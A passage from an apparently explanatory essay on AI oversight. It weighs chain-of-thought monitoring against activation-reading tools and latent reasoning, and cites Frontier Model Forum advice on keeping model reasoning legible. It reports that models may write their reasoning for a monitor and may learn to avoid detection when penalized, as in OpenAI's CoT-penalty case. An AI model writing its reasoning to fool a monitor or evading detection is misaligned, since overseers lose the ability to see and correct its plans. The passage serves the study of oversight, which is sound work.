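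Another argument is that a model that has learned from text about CoT monitoring may write its CoT partly for a monitor, but wouldn't shape its internal vectors that way. Tools that read activations might therefore give a more accurate picture of its reasoning. However, researchers can also use these tools on models that reason in readable text, so they don't have to give up the text to get this benefit. If a developer penalized a model whenever one of these tools detected a bad plan, the model could learn to avoid detection, as models did when OpenAI penalized the content of their CoTs.

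Latent reasoning would at least end any false confidence developers get from reading fluent English. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as behavioral tests and a better understanding of how training shapes a model's goals. OpenAI already says that alignment is its main protection against harm and that it is looking into monitoring activations. But it also says there is real uncertainty about whether its efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring. Even if the CoT is incomplete, giving it up before the alternatives work would leave developers with less evidence than they have now.

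An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its CoT much harder to read. It adds that other considerations may override this one. A developer could apply this advice to latent reasoning, which is a deliberate design choice, though the advice would be harder to follow if the gain in capability were large. The advice is less useful for gains from pretraining. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so a developer can't easily reject the no-CoT ability that comes with lower perplexity.
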